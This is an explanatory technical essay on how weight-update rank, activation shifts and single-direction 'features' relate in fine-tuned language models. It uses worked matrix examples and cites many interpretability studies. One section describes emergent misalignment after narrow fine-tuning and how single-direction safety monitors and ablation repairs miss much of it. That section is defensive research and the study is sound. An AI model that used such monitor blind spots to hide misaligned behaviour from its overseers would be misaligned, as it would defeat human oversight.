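# Weight-update rank and the dimensionality of a learned behaviour change

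## Three things that can be low-dimensional: the weight update, the activation shift and the behaviour

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that already works. A developer trains a language model on a smaller set of examples, such as medical answers or computer code, which changes how it behaves. The training changes the model's weights, which are the numbers stored in it. The model then computes different activations, or internal values, when it processes the same text, and these lead to different answers.

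Researchers call a change low-dimensional when one or a few directions account for most of it. They apply the term to a weight update of rank one, to activations that all shift in the same direction, and to a behaviour that "is a single direction". These claims concern different objects, though they are easy to confuse. A low-rank weight update can change behaviour in many ways, and a high-rank update can move the activations almost entirely along one line.

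### Weights, the residual stream and rank

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back to it, and the model predicts the next token from the final state. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, made every measurement on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 48 layers and 5,120 entries in each residual stream vector. Most of the computation inside a layer is multiplication by weight matrices, with non-linear steps in between. A weight matrix W turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx.

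Fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, and ΔW is the weight update. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which its output can point. If the rank is one, then ΔW x is a multiple of the same vector whatever x is. Every rank-one matrix has the form

ΔW = b aᵀ, so that ΔW x = (a · x) b.

The dot product a · x is a single number that measures how far the input points along a, and it scales b. So a is the read direction and b is the write direction. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) records this number for each update at each token and studies the values.

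For example, let a = (2, −1) and b = (1, 2). Then ΔW has rows (2, −1) and (4, −2), and it acts on four inputs as follows.

| Input x | a · x | Output ΔW x |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | (2, 4) |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (−1, −2) |
| (3, 1) | 5 | (5, 10) |
| (1, 2) | 0 | (0, 0) |

Every output of the update lies on the line through the origin and (1, 2), but its size and sign depend on the input, and for some inputs it is zero. A rank-one update can also change every weight. If the original W had the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), the new matrix has the rows (3, −1) and (4, −1), so all four entries are different.

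Singular values add to the rank a measure of how strong each direction is. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it maps to perpendicular output directions, scaling each by its own factor. These factors are the singular values, and the rank is the number of nonzero ones. In the example they are 5 and 0. If the entry −2 is changed to −1.9, they become about 4.96 and 0.04. The matrix now strictly has rank two, although its second direction has little effect. Real updates are more like this altered matrix. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, notes that they strictly have full rank, which is why researchers use various measures of effective rank that discount the weak directions.

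A developer can also impose a low rank from the start. *LoRA* (2021) introduced the low-rank adapter, which freezes W and trains only two thin matrices, B and A, with ΔW = BA and a chosen rank r much smaller than the dimensions of W. The method was motivated by the hypothesis that the updates needed for a specific task have a low "intrinsic rank". At r = 1, the adapter is b aᵀ. For a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix, it has 10,240 trainable numbers. Full fine-tuning has 26.2 million, since it can change every weight, and it doesn't limit the rank. Implementations usually also multiply BA by a fixed constant, which changes the update's magnitude but not its rank.

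The rank in a description like "rank-1 fine-tune" is the rank of the update to each adapted matrix. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* describes a "rank-1" fine-tune of a 32-billion-parameter model with adapters on seven matrices in every layer, so the model gained seven read directions and seven write directions per layer. Other experiments use one adapter in one layer. Both are called "rank one", but a claim about a single direction is much harder to defend for the model with adapters in every layer.

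### The activation shift and the shift matrix

Run the original and the fine-tuned model on the same text, stop both at the same token and the same layer, and subtract:

Δh(x) = h_fine-tuned(x) − h_original(x).

This difference is the activation shift for input x. Placing the shifts for many inputs as columns gives the shift matrix, which has a rank and singular values like any other matrix. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, calls this matrix the "modification matrix" and defines it using residual-stream activations. The four outputs in the table above form a shift matrix with rows (2, −1, 5, 0) and (4, −2, 10, 0), which has rank one.

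The shift matrix depends on the weights, the inputs and where in the network it is measured. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) writes the adapter's contribution to the residual stream as BAx, up to a constant, and says the effective rank of this contribution may be substantially larger than r. That cannot be true of a single adapter's own output, because every BAx is a combination of the r columns of B. It can be true later in the network, after other layers have processed the change and other adapters have added theirs.

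### What it means to call a behaviour one feature

Claims about behaviour rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models encode concepts as directions among their activations. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) puts it in plain terms: projecting an activation onto a feature's direction measures how strongly the model represents the input as having that property. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the formal version. An activation is a sum

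h(x) = z₁(x) v₁ + z₂(x) v₂ + … + z_M(x) v_M,

where each v is a fixed direction and each z is the strength of one feature in this input, such as whether the text is about cats. There can be far more features than dimensions, provided that only a few are active at a time.

It is still unclear whether models are built this way. Peng and colleagues list reasons for doubt. Sparse autoencoders, the auxiliary networks trained to find such features, find different features when only the random seed changes, and a broad feature in a small autoencoder can split into narrower ones in a larger one. Their tests were more favourable to the hypothesis. About 70% of the features in autoencoders of size 4,096 had matches in every larger size up to 131,072, though the tests used two text-embedding models and no chat model.

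Calling a *behaviour* one feature adds a causal claim. One direction has to represent the behaviour, with a strength that is high when the behaviour appears and low when it does not, and changing that direction has to change the behaviour. Researchers can add a multiple of a fixed steering vector v to the activation h, so that h becomes h + cv, or they can ablate the direction by removing the component of h along v, which for a v of length one gives h − (v · h)v. The direction is sufficient for the behaviour if adding v produces it, and necessary if ablating v makes it disappear.

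The two tests often give different answers. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), adding one direction was enough to make a model's responses derail. Ablating the same direction at all 80 layers cut the derailments from 21 of 50 to 9 of 50 on one half of the data, and from 23 to 5 on the other. Ablating a random direction made almost no difference. The sufficiency test alone would have supported too strong a claim. The paper concludes that the direction carries "most of the behavior rather than all of it", which seems the right way to report such a result.

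### From "a rank-one update suffices" to "the behaviour is one feature"

A single rank-one adapter can write to only one line. Even if the adapter produces a new behaviour in full, that line is not necessarily the behaviour itself. Altaf begins an argument for more careful measurement with the intuition behind equating the two: "A low-rank update suggests a small, targeted change", while a full-rank update suggests a diffuse one.

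Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) come close to this conclusion in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*. They studied models that can describe habits learned in fine-tuning without being trained to describe them. For example, a model trained to pick risky gambles reports a taste for risk. Models with a single rank-one adapter in one layer gave self-aware answers in 100% of test responses on risk and 85% on insecure code, compared with 100% and 82% for models with rank-32 adapters throughout. On a word-guessing game, the rank-one models scored somewhat lower, with 66% and 56% for two target words, compared with 72% and 68%. The researchers conclude that self-awareness emerges as a "domain-specific, linear feature".

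They also found single steering vectors that matched the rank-one adapter's results, which is better evidence than rank alone. But these experiments only test whether a single direction is sufficient to produce the self-descriptions. None of them removed the learned direction from the fine-tuned model to see whether the self-descriptions stop.

The inference is sometimes nearly right. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examines cases where fine-tuning on narrow data has surprisingly wide effects. In many of them, the adapter "essentially adds a constant steering vector". When that holds, a rank-one update is much the same as a single direction. This has to be checked in each case, because a rank-one update does not have to add a constant, and a · x can vary between inputs and even change sign, as in the table. The later layers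 are also non-linear, so they can turn the same kind of shift into different effects in different contexts.

A rank-one weight update can improve a behaviour that involves more than one feature, such as image captioning. Zhao, Han and Hovy (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Enough?*, fine-tuned a vision-language model to describe photographs. Ordinary rank-one adapters trained badly and scored 98.1 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions. Rank-one adapters with a better starting direction scored 140.6, slightly above the 138.5 of rank-eight adapters. The pretrained model already had most of the abilities needed, and a rank-one change in each adapted matrix was enough to put them to use. Zhao and colleagues "do not claim that a single rank-1 direction captures all task-relevant variation".

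### From "the shift is nearly one direction" to "the weight change was small or low-rank"

The opposite mistake is to conclude, from a shift matrix dominated by one direction, that fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly or only in a few directions. The inference is appealing partly because a rank-one update does shift its own output along one line, but higher-rank updates can also produce such a shift. A popular view of alignment training adds to the appeal. Altaf describes this view, the superficial alignment hypothesis, as the claim that such training mostly teaches a model what style to answer in, and points out that anyone who accepts it might expect a small, structured change to the weights.

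Shifts that lie on one line don't show that the weight update is small, because multiplying ΔW in the example by a thousand would leave them on the same line. They don't show that the update is low-rank either, because a shift matrix contains only the update's effect on the tested inputs. If those inputs all lie close to one line, even a full-rank update moves the activations along close to one line. *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?* (2026) makes a similar distinction for attention, where the rank an adapter needs to reproduce a function on task inputs can differ from the rank its singular values suggest. Nakamura warns that a distributed, non-linear computation will test as low-rank whenever its result lies in a small part of the residual stream.

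Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) provide some experimental evidence for this in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They tracked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters along seven directions for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. One axis explained 78.6% of the variance in how fine-tuning moved the models. Nearly the same axis appeared with adapters of rank 4, 16 and 128, and with full fine-tuning, so the rank could not be inferred from the axis alone. The evidence is indirect because they averaged each model's shift over 115 prompts and compared the averages across training runs. The 78.6% therefore does not describe how shifts vary across inputs within one model.

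### What goes wrong in a monitor or a repair

These distinctions matter most when someone builds a safety tool on a single direction. Nghiem and colleagues wanted to detect emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, from activations alone. A monitor that used only the dominant axis missed 18.9% of the dangerous checkpoints (saved copies of a model in training), while one that used all seven trait directions missed 1.8%. Two training runs of a Llama model had almost the same score on the main axis, yet one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. So an axis can dominate the shift and still miss much of the difference between a safe model and a dangerous one. The choice of directions matters as well as their number, since a monitor that used seven random directions missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints.

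Attempts to repair a model run into the same problem. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) ablated a misaligned model's own "persona" direction, and its rate of misaligned answers fell from 21% to 10%. A developer who assumed that this one direction was the whole behaviour would have expected a rate near zero. When they instead steered a model away from the direction while it trained on bad medical advice, the rate rose from about 24% to about 50%. Steering away from matched random directions produced no such rise. They describe the persona as a structured subspace containing several related directions.

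It also matters whether a repair acts on activations or on weights. Nadaf removed a small subspace from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to none, although the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. Removing the same subspace from the weight gradient, which sets each training step, left the rate at about 27%. These results come from one model, but they suggest that finding the right subspace in the activations is not enough to know where to constrain the weights.

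## What a rank-one update guarantees at its own layer, and what later layers do to it

A rank-one update guarantees only that everything it adds to the output of its own matrix lies on a single line. But some matrices don't write directly to the residual stream, and dozens of layers can follow the update, so the resulting change may no longer lie on a single line by the time it affects the model's answer.

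### The guarantee, and what it leaves open

Suppose that fine-tuning changes a single matrix W by the rank-one update b aᵀ. Nothing before W has changed, so both models feed it the same input x, and the shift at its output is just the update's own output, (a · x) b. For inputs x₁, …, xₙ, the shift matrix is

[(a · x₁) b, …, (a · xₙ) b] = b (a · x₁, …, a · xₙ).

A rank-one update is a column times a row, so it can change its own matrix's output only along one fixed direction. This holds for any text, including text unlike the training data. The analysis is less simple when many matrices have rank-one adapters, because the later adapters receive inputs that the earlier ones have already changed.

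A rank-one update always changes the layer's output along b, but the size and sign of the change depend on a · x. If we write each input as x = m + e, where m is the average input and e is the deviation from it, then a · x = a · m + a · e. If a · m is 10 and a · e rarely exceeds 0.5 in either direction, the update adds roughly 10b at every token and acts as a steering vector. *Why Steering Works* (2026) treats such a vector as a change to the layer's bias, the constant that a layer can add to its output. This case is plausible because language models often have a few directions in which activations are very large and almost the same for every input. If a points along one of these directions, a · x is nearly constant.

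If a · m is close to zero, the deviations determine the strength. The update then adds b for some inputs, subtracts it for others and barely affects the rest. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (Meral, Oktay and colleagues, 2026) describes a rank-one adapter in general as "a steering vector with an input-dependent weight". *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) similarly interprets the rows of A in higher-rank adapters as conditions and the columns of B as the directions to steer in when those conditions hold. Distinguishing the constant case from the variable one requires the values of a · x on real inputs, since b is the same in both.

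*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (Zhang, Shang and Li, 2026) constructs an input-dependent correction of this kind to stop models from reciting their training data. The method subtracts a multiple of (u · h) v from the activation h, where u picks out the states in which recitation is likely and v is the direction that makes it less likely. It keeps u and v separate because the best direction for recognising such a state may not be the best for changing the next word. The finished method also has a threshold, below which it does nothing. A rank-one weight update has no threshold, so calling it "gated" is slightly inaccurate. The input can strengthen, weaken or reverse the update's effect, which is exactly zero only where a · x = 0.

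Letting the strength vary seems to matter in practice. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) fits rank-one interventions that imitate the effect of a prompt, with a strength estimated separately for each token, and these outperformed existing steering methods. Prompting still did better on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, because the more complex instructions exceeded what a rank-one intervention could represent, even with varying strength.

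### Which matrices pass the guarantee on to the residual stream

A standard transformer layer has two parts that add to the residual stream. Attention copies information between tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token separately. Whether a rank-one update shifts the residual stream along one line depends on which matrix it changes.

| Updated matrix | Role in the layer | Do all its shifts in the residual stream lie on one line? |
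|---|---|---|
| MLP down-projection | Writes the MLP's result | Yes |
| Attention output | Writes the attention heads' results | Yes |
| Value | Sets what a head copies from each token | Yes with one head, otherwise only in special cases |
| Query, key | Set which tokens a head copies from | No |
| MLP gate, up-projection | Compute the MLP's intermediate values | No |

The down-projection and output matrices are the simple cases because the layer adds their outputs directly to the residual stream. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that projecting one direction out of a head's output matrix deletes exactly one term from the residual stream, a fixed vector times a number that depends on the input.

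A head at token i outputs a weighted average of value vectors, Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight from token i to token j. A rank-one update to the value matrix adds (a · xⱼ) b to each value vector, which changes the average by b Σⱼ αᵢⱼ (a · xⱼ). The output matrix Wₒ then maps b to the fixed vector Wₒb, so with a single head every shift is a multiple of Wₒb.

Real models have many heads, each with its own attention weights. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) gives a multi-head formula for an adapted attention layer, in which each head passes its own weighted average through its own block of the output matrix. If b has a part in each of H heads, the shift is a sum of H fixed vectors whose coefficients can vary independently from text to text, so the shifts can span up to H dimensions. But if a · xⱼ is the same for every token, the coefficients are all equal, because each head's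 attention weights sum to one, and the shifts lie on one line.

Query and key updates lose the guarantee at once. The score between tokens i and j is qᵢ · kⱼ/√d, where d here is the size of the head's query and key vectors. A rank-one query update adds (a · xᵢ)(b · kⱼ)/√d to it. A softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, which makes the head's output change by

Σⱼ (α′ᵢⱼ − αᵢⱼ) vⱼ,

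where α′ is the new weight. The write direction b has disappeared from the result, which is a mixture of value vectors from the current text. Take a text with two tokens whose values are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Moving 0.1 of the attention from the first token to the second shifts the output by (−0.1, 0.1). In another text, with values (2, 1) and (0, 1), the same move shifts it by (−0.2, 0). If the update raises every score for a token by the same amount, the softmax cancels it and nothing happens at all.

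In the MLP, entry-by-entry multiplication can make the direction of a rank-one update's effect depend on the input. Most current language models compute W_d(φ(W_g x) ⊙ W_u x), where W_g, W_u and W_d are the gate, up- and down-projection matrices, φ is a non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small change to W_d affects the output directly, while the effects of small changes to W_g and W_u are multiplied by factors that depend on the input. A rank-one update baᵀ to W_u changes the output by (a · x) W_d(φ(W_g x) ⊙ b). The gate values φ(W_g x) rescale each entry of b separately and differ between inputs, so the direction of the change differs too.

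These results assume the standard layout. The table would need changes for models that normalise a layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, or that use one projection for both keys and values.

### The linear-attention theorem

*Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) proves a version of this division for linear attention, a simplified form of attention without the softmax. In that setting, a rank-one update to the value or output matrix always shifts the residual stream along one fixed direction, whatever the data, while a rank-one update to the query or key matrix shifts it in directions that depend on the context.

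In linear attention, a head outputs Σⱼ (qᵢ · kⱼ) vⱼ, and a rank-one query update changes this by (a · xᵢ) Σⱼ (b · kⱼ) vⱼ. The sum includes the keys and values of every token in the context, so the direction of the change generally differs between contexts. If the contexts are all alike, the sum barely changes, and a query update can look like a steering vector. The paper accordingly finds that the resemblance depends on the distribution of inputs. A developer who tests on a narrow set of prompts could therefore see a single direction where broader testing would show several.

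The experiments agreed with the theorem. Value and output updates gave activation shifts of rank exactly one. Query and key updates gave shifts less dominated by a single direction, and they needed larger weight changes for comparable effects on behaviour. When all the attention matrices were trainable, changes in where the model attended contributed meaningfully, and their effect was not simply additive with that of changes in what the model wrote.

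The output-matrix result also holds for ordinary transformers, since it requires no assumption about how the model computes attention weights. The value-matrix result holds for a single head but not, in general, for several. With softmax attention, the shift produced by a query or key update can vary with the context at least as much as in the setting above. These results don't cover what happens after the shift enters the residual stream and the next layer processes it.

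### Following the shift through later layers

Let F stand for all the computation between the updated layer and some later point in the network. Without the update, the later activation is F(h). With it, the activation is F(h + (a · x) b). A Taylor expansion gives the difference:

F(h + (a · x) b) − F(h) = (a · x) J(x) b + R(x).

J(x) is the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of F at h. Each of its entries is the rate at which one entry of the later activation changes with one entry of the earlier activation. If the second derivatives of F along the path are at most K in size, the remainder R(x) has size at most ½ K (a · x)² ‖b‖².

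The layers of a transformer are not linear, so J(x)b can point in a different direction for each input x. If F were linear, J would be the same matrix for every input, and all the shifts would lie along the single vector Jb. Even a very small rank-one update can produce a high-rank shift downstream, because halving the push cuts the bound on R to a quarter but leaves the differences between J(x)b and J(x′)b unchanged relative to the size of the shift.

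However, layers only add to the residual stream, so J(x) has the form I + M(x), where I is the identity matrix and M(x) is the contribution of the layers in between. The original push (a · x) b therefore remains, and the layers in between add (a · x) M(x) b. If this added part is small, or points the same way for most inputs, the later shift stays close to one line. Whether either condition holds has to be tested empirically.

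### A bound, and a measured gap

Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, use the same expansion to convert adapters into steering vectors. They take the derivative with respect to the adapter's strength t, where t = 0 is the original model and t = 1 is the model with the full adapter. For one adapter, the error of the first-order approximation at a layer with d entries satisfies

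‖r(t)‖ ≤ ½ t² Σᵢ sup |∂²hᵢ/∂t²|,

where hᵢ is the i-th entry of the activation, i runs from 1 to d, and sup means the largest value between zero and t. With several adapters, a matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) replaces the single one.

The derivative still depends on the input, so it isn't yet a steering vector. Kunda and colleagues average it over a set of prompts and show that the mean squared error from averaging is at most L²Q²/2, where L is the largest distance between two inputs in the set and Q is the largest rate at which the derivative changes with the input. If Q is zero, the adapter's first-order effect is the same for every input and averaging introduces no error. L and Q are both worst-case values, so the true error can be far smaller than the bound.

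They also tested the derived vectors. They trained adapters to make three models use elaborate analogies, write in bullet points or use ornate language, and measured how often the answers showed each behaviour, alone and in combination. The table compares the adapters with the vectors derived from them at every layer.

| Model | Adapters | Derived vectors | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
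| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 89.4% | 76.4% | 13.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 76.7% | 32.6% | 44.1 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 68.5% | 33.7% | 34.8 |

The size of the drop varied widely between behaviours. On Mistral, bullet points fell from 91.2% to 64.1%, while analogies fell from 77.5% to 0.3%. A suitable analogy depends on the question much more than bullet points do, so a constant vector might well be a poorer substitute in that case. But on Qwen the vectors kept most of the analogies (69.8%, compared with 82.8%), so this is at best a partial explanation.

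The gap cannot all be attributed to the effect of later layers on a rank-one shift. The adapters had rank 8 and were applied to every projection in every layer. Averaging also discards any variation in the adapter's own strength, which exists before later layers act on the shift. On Mistral, vectors at a single layer scored 40.7%, more than vectors at all layers, so some of the loss there comes from many vectors acting together. Kunda and colleagues also tried a way of combining adapters that keeps the second derivatives small. It raised the scores of the all-layer vectors by 4.8, 2.8 and 0.6 points, which is the direction the bounds suggest, but these gains were far too small to close the gap.

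The averaged derivative is also not necessarily the best constant vector. Meral and colleagues studied image generators tuned by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better outputs. For a model tuned to render text in images, adding the average activation change recovered 21.5% of the improvement, while adding constant vectors fitted to match the tuned model's output recovered 94.4%. Kunda and colleagues measured the loss from only one way of deriving the vector, so a fitted vector might have lost less.

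### How later layers shrink, amplify and redirect a shift

Most transformer layers rescale the residual stream before using it, a step called *normalisation*. A simple version divides a vector by its length, so the effect of a fixed push depends on the activation it is added to. Suppose the push is (1, 0). If the activation is (10, 0), the push has no effect after normalisation, because the vector already points that way. If the activation is (0, 10), the normalised vector shifts by about (0.10, −0.005). If it is (0, 2), the shift is about (0.45, −0.11), which is more than four times as large as the previous shift and in a slightly different direction.

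To first order, normalisation removes the part of b that lies along the activation and divides the rest by the activation's length. Steering can change the length of a token's activation or its angle to the concept direction, and *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering* separates these two geometric effects. Adding a vector usually causes both.

The disturbance can begin inside the updated layer. In many models, the MLP receives the residual stream after attention has added to it, so changing an attention head alters the MLP's output in the same layer. Khemais derives this knock-on effect exactly, as a Jacobian term plus a remainder that grows at most with the square of the change. In small transformers trained on an artificial task, the larger the effect was, the worse a purely additive model predicted the edited network, with a rank correlation of −0.83 across 39 ways of removing components.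 The first 14 cases suggested a clean threshold between good and bad predictions, but it did not hold when the other 25 were included.

Attention can alter a shift in more ways. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) points out that a shift in the residual stream changes queries, keys, values and MLP outputs at once, which makes its effect on attention hard to isolate. The values carry the shift from token to token, while the changed queries and keys alter which tokens the model attends to. This change in attention could send the same shift in a different direction for each text.

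Changes in attention scores hardly mattered when steering at least one behaviour. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) steered three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters towards or away from refusing requests. When they froze all attention scores at their unsteered values, the steering lost only 8.83% of its performance. Its most important routes ran through the attention values, the MLPs and the final output step, and almost none ran through queries or keys. This is evidence that a shift can pass through many layers without much change in where the model attends, though steering works unusually well for refusal, and the MLPs along the way are still non-linear.

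*Activation functions* inside the MLP let a push through for some inputs and block it for others. In a gated MLP, they can also amplify it. The expansion by Adila and colleagues multiplies the part of the push that reaches the gate by the corresponding up-projection value. If that value is 20 for one input and 0.1 for another, the same push has 200 times as much effect on the first input, all else being equal. Each unit has its own factor, so the push changes direction as well as size.

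### From rank one to rank two, and to rank d

A ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, is enough to raise the rank. Suppose an update has added the same vector, (2, 2), to each of three activations just before a ReLU.

| Activation | ReLU without the push | After adding (2, 2) | ReLU with the push | Shift after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −3) | (1, 0) | (3, −1) | (3, 0) | (2, 0) |
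| (−3, 1) | (0, 1) | (−1, 3) | (0, 3) | (0, 2) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (2, 2) |

Before the ReLU, the three shifts are identical and their matrix has rank one, with singular values of about 4.90 and 0. After it, the matrix has rank two, with singular values of about 3.46 and 2. The second direction holds a quarter of the total squared size, which is too much to be one of the negligible directions that effective rank is meant to discount.

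For the first activation, only the first unit is on, so the Jacobian J keeps the first entry of the push and sets the second to zero. For the second activation, J keeps only the second entry, and for the third it keeps both. The push doesn't switch any unit on or off, so the remainder R is zero and the increase in rank comes entirely from the differences in J. A push of (0.02, 0.02) would give a rank-two shift matrix with the same proportions.

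A larger push also makes the remainder nonzero. Adding (4, 4) to (1, −3) gives (5, 1), and the shift after the ReLU is (4, 1). The first-order formula predicts (4, 0) because it treats the second unit as still off, but the push turns that unit on.

The construction extends to any number of units d. Let the push be (c, c, …, c) with c greater than zero, and take d inputs, where input i has a 1 in position i and −(c + 1) everywhere else. The push raises the negative entries only to −1, so the ReLU still sets them to zero, and its output shifts by c in position i and by zero elsewhere. Stacked as rows, the d shifts form c times the identity matrix, which has rank d. All its singular values equal c, so no direction dominates. In a layer with 5,120 units, one constant push can produce shifts in 5,120 independent directions.

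These inputs are artificial, and real activations may repeat a few patterns that keep the rank low. Later layers can also lower the rank. A unit that adds the two entries in the table would turn the three shifts into 2, 2 and 4, which all lie on one line. The example therefore shows that a rank-one update, or even a perfectly constant push, doesn't guarantee a low-rank change in later layers, but not that the rank will grow in a given model.

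### One control parameter is not one feature

Someone who takes the behaviour to be one feature can accept all of this. They might answer that although the downstream shift may spread over many directions, a single number, the adapter's strength t, still controls it. The behaviour disappears when t is zero and all its parts return as t increases, so it looks like a single thing, however complicated the mechanism behind it.

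A single number can control a weight update of any rank, not just rank one. For any update ΔW, varying t from 0 to 1 in W + tΔW moves the model from its original state to its fine-tuned one. Kunda and colleagues scale rank-8 adapters spread over whole networks in this way. Having one such control doesn't show that the model learned only one feature, since full fine-tuning on a hundred unrelated tasks can be controlled the same way.

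A rank-one update to a single matrix can only push that matrix's output along b. At a given token, the size of the push is t(a · x). As t varies, the model's behaviour follows a curve, which can bend through a space of many dimensions. For example, if the update adds t(1, 1) to the activation (−1, −3) before a ReLU, both outputs stay at zero until t reaches 1. Between 1 and 3, only the first unit responds, and beyond 3 both do. If the first unit made a model flatter its users and the second made it give dangerous advice, then t = 2 would produce flattery alone and t = 4 would produce both.

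The bend is compatible with the one-feature reading, since a single feature could have symptoms that appear at different strengths. But varying t can't separate the symptoms, because it reaches only the points on one curve, whereas a push along (1, 0) could turn on the first unit as strongly as desired and leave the second off. To show that the symptoms share one feature, a researcher has to change the model in other ways and check that the symptoms still move together. This check matters because the two Llama runs that Nghiem and colleagues compared had nearly equal scores on the main axis but very different rates of misalignment.

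The same setting of the control can also do different things for different inputs. The clearest demonstration comes from image generators. For each of six tuned image models, Meral and colleagues added a fixed set of vectors to the original model, the same for every prompt, and recovered between 90.0% and 96.3% of the improvement from tuning. The vectors for text rendering contain no information about which words a user will ask for, yet the model rendered the requested words more accurately, so the original network had to supply everything specific to the prompt. Most of the gain disappeared when the researchers made the image tokens read the text keys and values of the unsteered model, which suggests that much of this prompt-specific processing happens in the attention between image and text. The set for one of these models contains 188 vectors rather than a single direction, but one multiplier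 can scale the whole set, and it controls a general ability to draw whatever the prompt requires. In language models, a constant vector has similarly produced a conditional backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present.

A direction that successfully controls a behaviour is not necessarily the only one that can. Cheng and colleagues compared refusal vectors obtained by different methods at the same layer and found cosine similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet the circuits through which the vectors acted (the sets of connections that carried the effect) overlapped by roughly 90% or more, and each vector worked well through the circuits found for the others. Different vectors can therefore control refusal through much the same circuits, and calling any one of them "the refusal feature" would leave the others unexplained.

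A rank-one result supports the claim that one control parameter is enough to produce the change. A developer can log a · x to see where the update acts most strongly, or lower t to weaken it. But a monitor built on b at the updated layer could miss the same behaviour when a different change to the activations causes it.

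## How a high-rank update can shift activations along almost one direction

A high-rank weight update can write to thousands of directions, yet the shifts it produces can lie close to a single line. Wang and colleagues found this for rank-64 adapters, which acted much like one added vector. When the inputs to an update are similar, the shifts can be similar too, and most of the update's rank then has little effect. Later layers can further reduce how much of that rank affects the model's output.

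### The rank inequality

Suppose that fine-tuning changes one matrix, and let X be the matrix whose columns are the inputs x₁, …, xₙ. The shift matrix at the output is ΔW X, and

rank(ΔW X) ≤ min(rank ΔW, rank X).

Each column of ΔW X is the shift that ΔW produces for one input, so the columns span at most as many directions as the rank of ΔW. If every input is a combination of k vectors v₁, …, vₖ, then every shift is the same combination of ΔW v₁, …, ΔW vₖ. A full-rank update to a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix therefore gives a shift matrix of rank at most three if the test inputs span only three directions. Similarly, 200 inputs give a shift matrix of rank at most 200.

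Real activations usually have small components in many directions, so their strict rank is high. A similar inequality holds for singular values, where the i-th largest singular value of ΔW X is at most the largest singular value of ΔW times the i-th largest of X. In directions where the inputs are small, only a large update can produce a sizeable shift. *Gated Subspace Inference for Transformer Acceleration* (2026) reports that products of weights and activations have low effective rank in GPT-2, GPT-J and OPT models with 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Those products use whole weight matrices rather than updates, but the inequality applies to both.

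*Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) extends the inequality to non-linear functions, using different notions of rank. One is the smallest number of values, computed from the input, that are enough to determine the function's output. The function that maps t to (t, t², t³) has rank one in this sense, although its outputs span three dimensions. The extended inequality therefore does not limit the rank of a shift matrix measured after non-linear layers.

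### Inputs that share a large mean

Each input is again the sum of the average input m and a deviation e, so the shift is ΔW m + ΔW e. The term ΔW m is the same for every input. If it is much larger than ΔW e, all the shifts are nearly the same, whatever the rank of ΔW.

In three dimensions, the update ΔW = 0.1·I multiplies every input by 0.1. Its three singular values are all 0.1, so no direction dominates the update. For the four inputs (10, ±0.5, ±0.5), the shifts are (1, ±0.05, ±0.05), and the shift matrix has singular values 2, 0.1 and 0.1. Their squares are 4, 0.01 and 0.01, so one direction accounts for 4/4.02, or 99.5%, of the total squared size of the shifts.

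The mean shift is (1, 0, 0). Subtracting it from each shift leaves (0, ±0.05, ±0.05), which spreads evenly over two directions. The shifts also stop being approximately low-rank when the inputs average to zero, as do (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), (0.5, −0.5, −0.5), (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5, 0.5).

| Shifts produced by ΔW = 0.1·I | Singular values | Share of squared size in the largest direction |
|---|---|---|
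| Inputs (10, ±0.5, ±0.5) | 2, 0.1, 0.1 | 99.5% |
| Same inputs, mean shift subtracted | 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 50% |
| Four inputs with mean zero | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 33.3% |

The update in this example has full rank, but a single number describes it. Trained updates can also combine high rank with few parameters. *HyperAdapt* (2025) adapts an n by m matrix with n + m trainable numbers, as many as a rank-one adapter has, and most of its updates are close to full rank.

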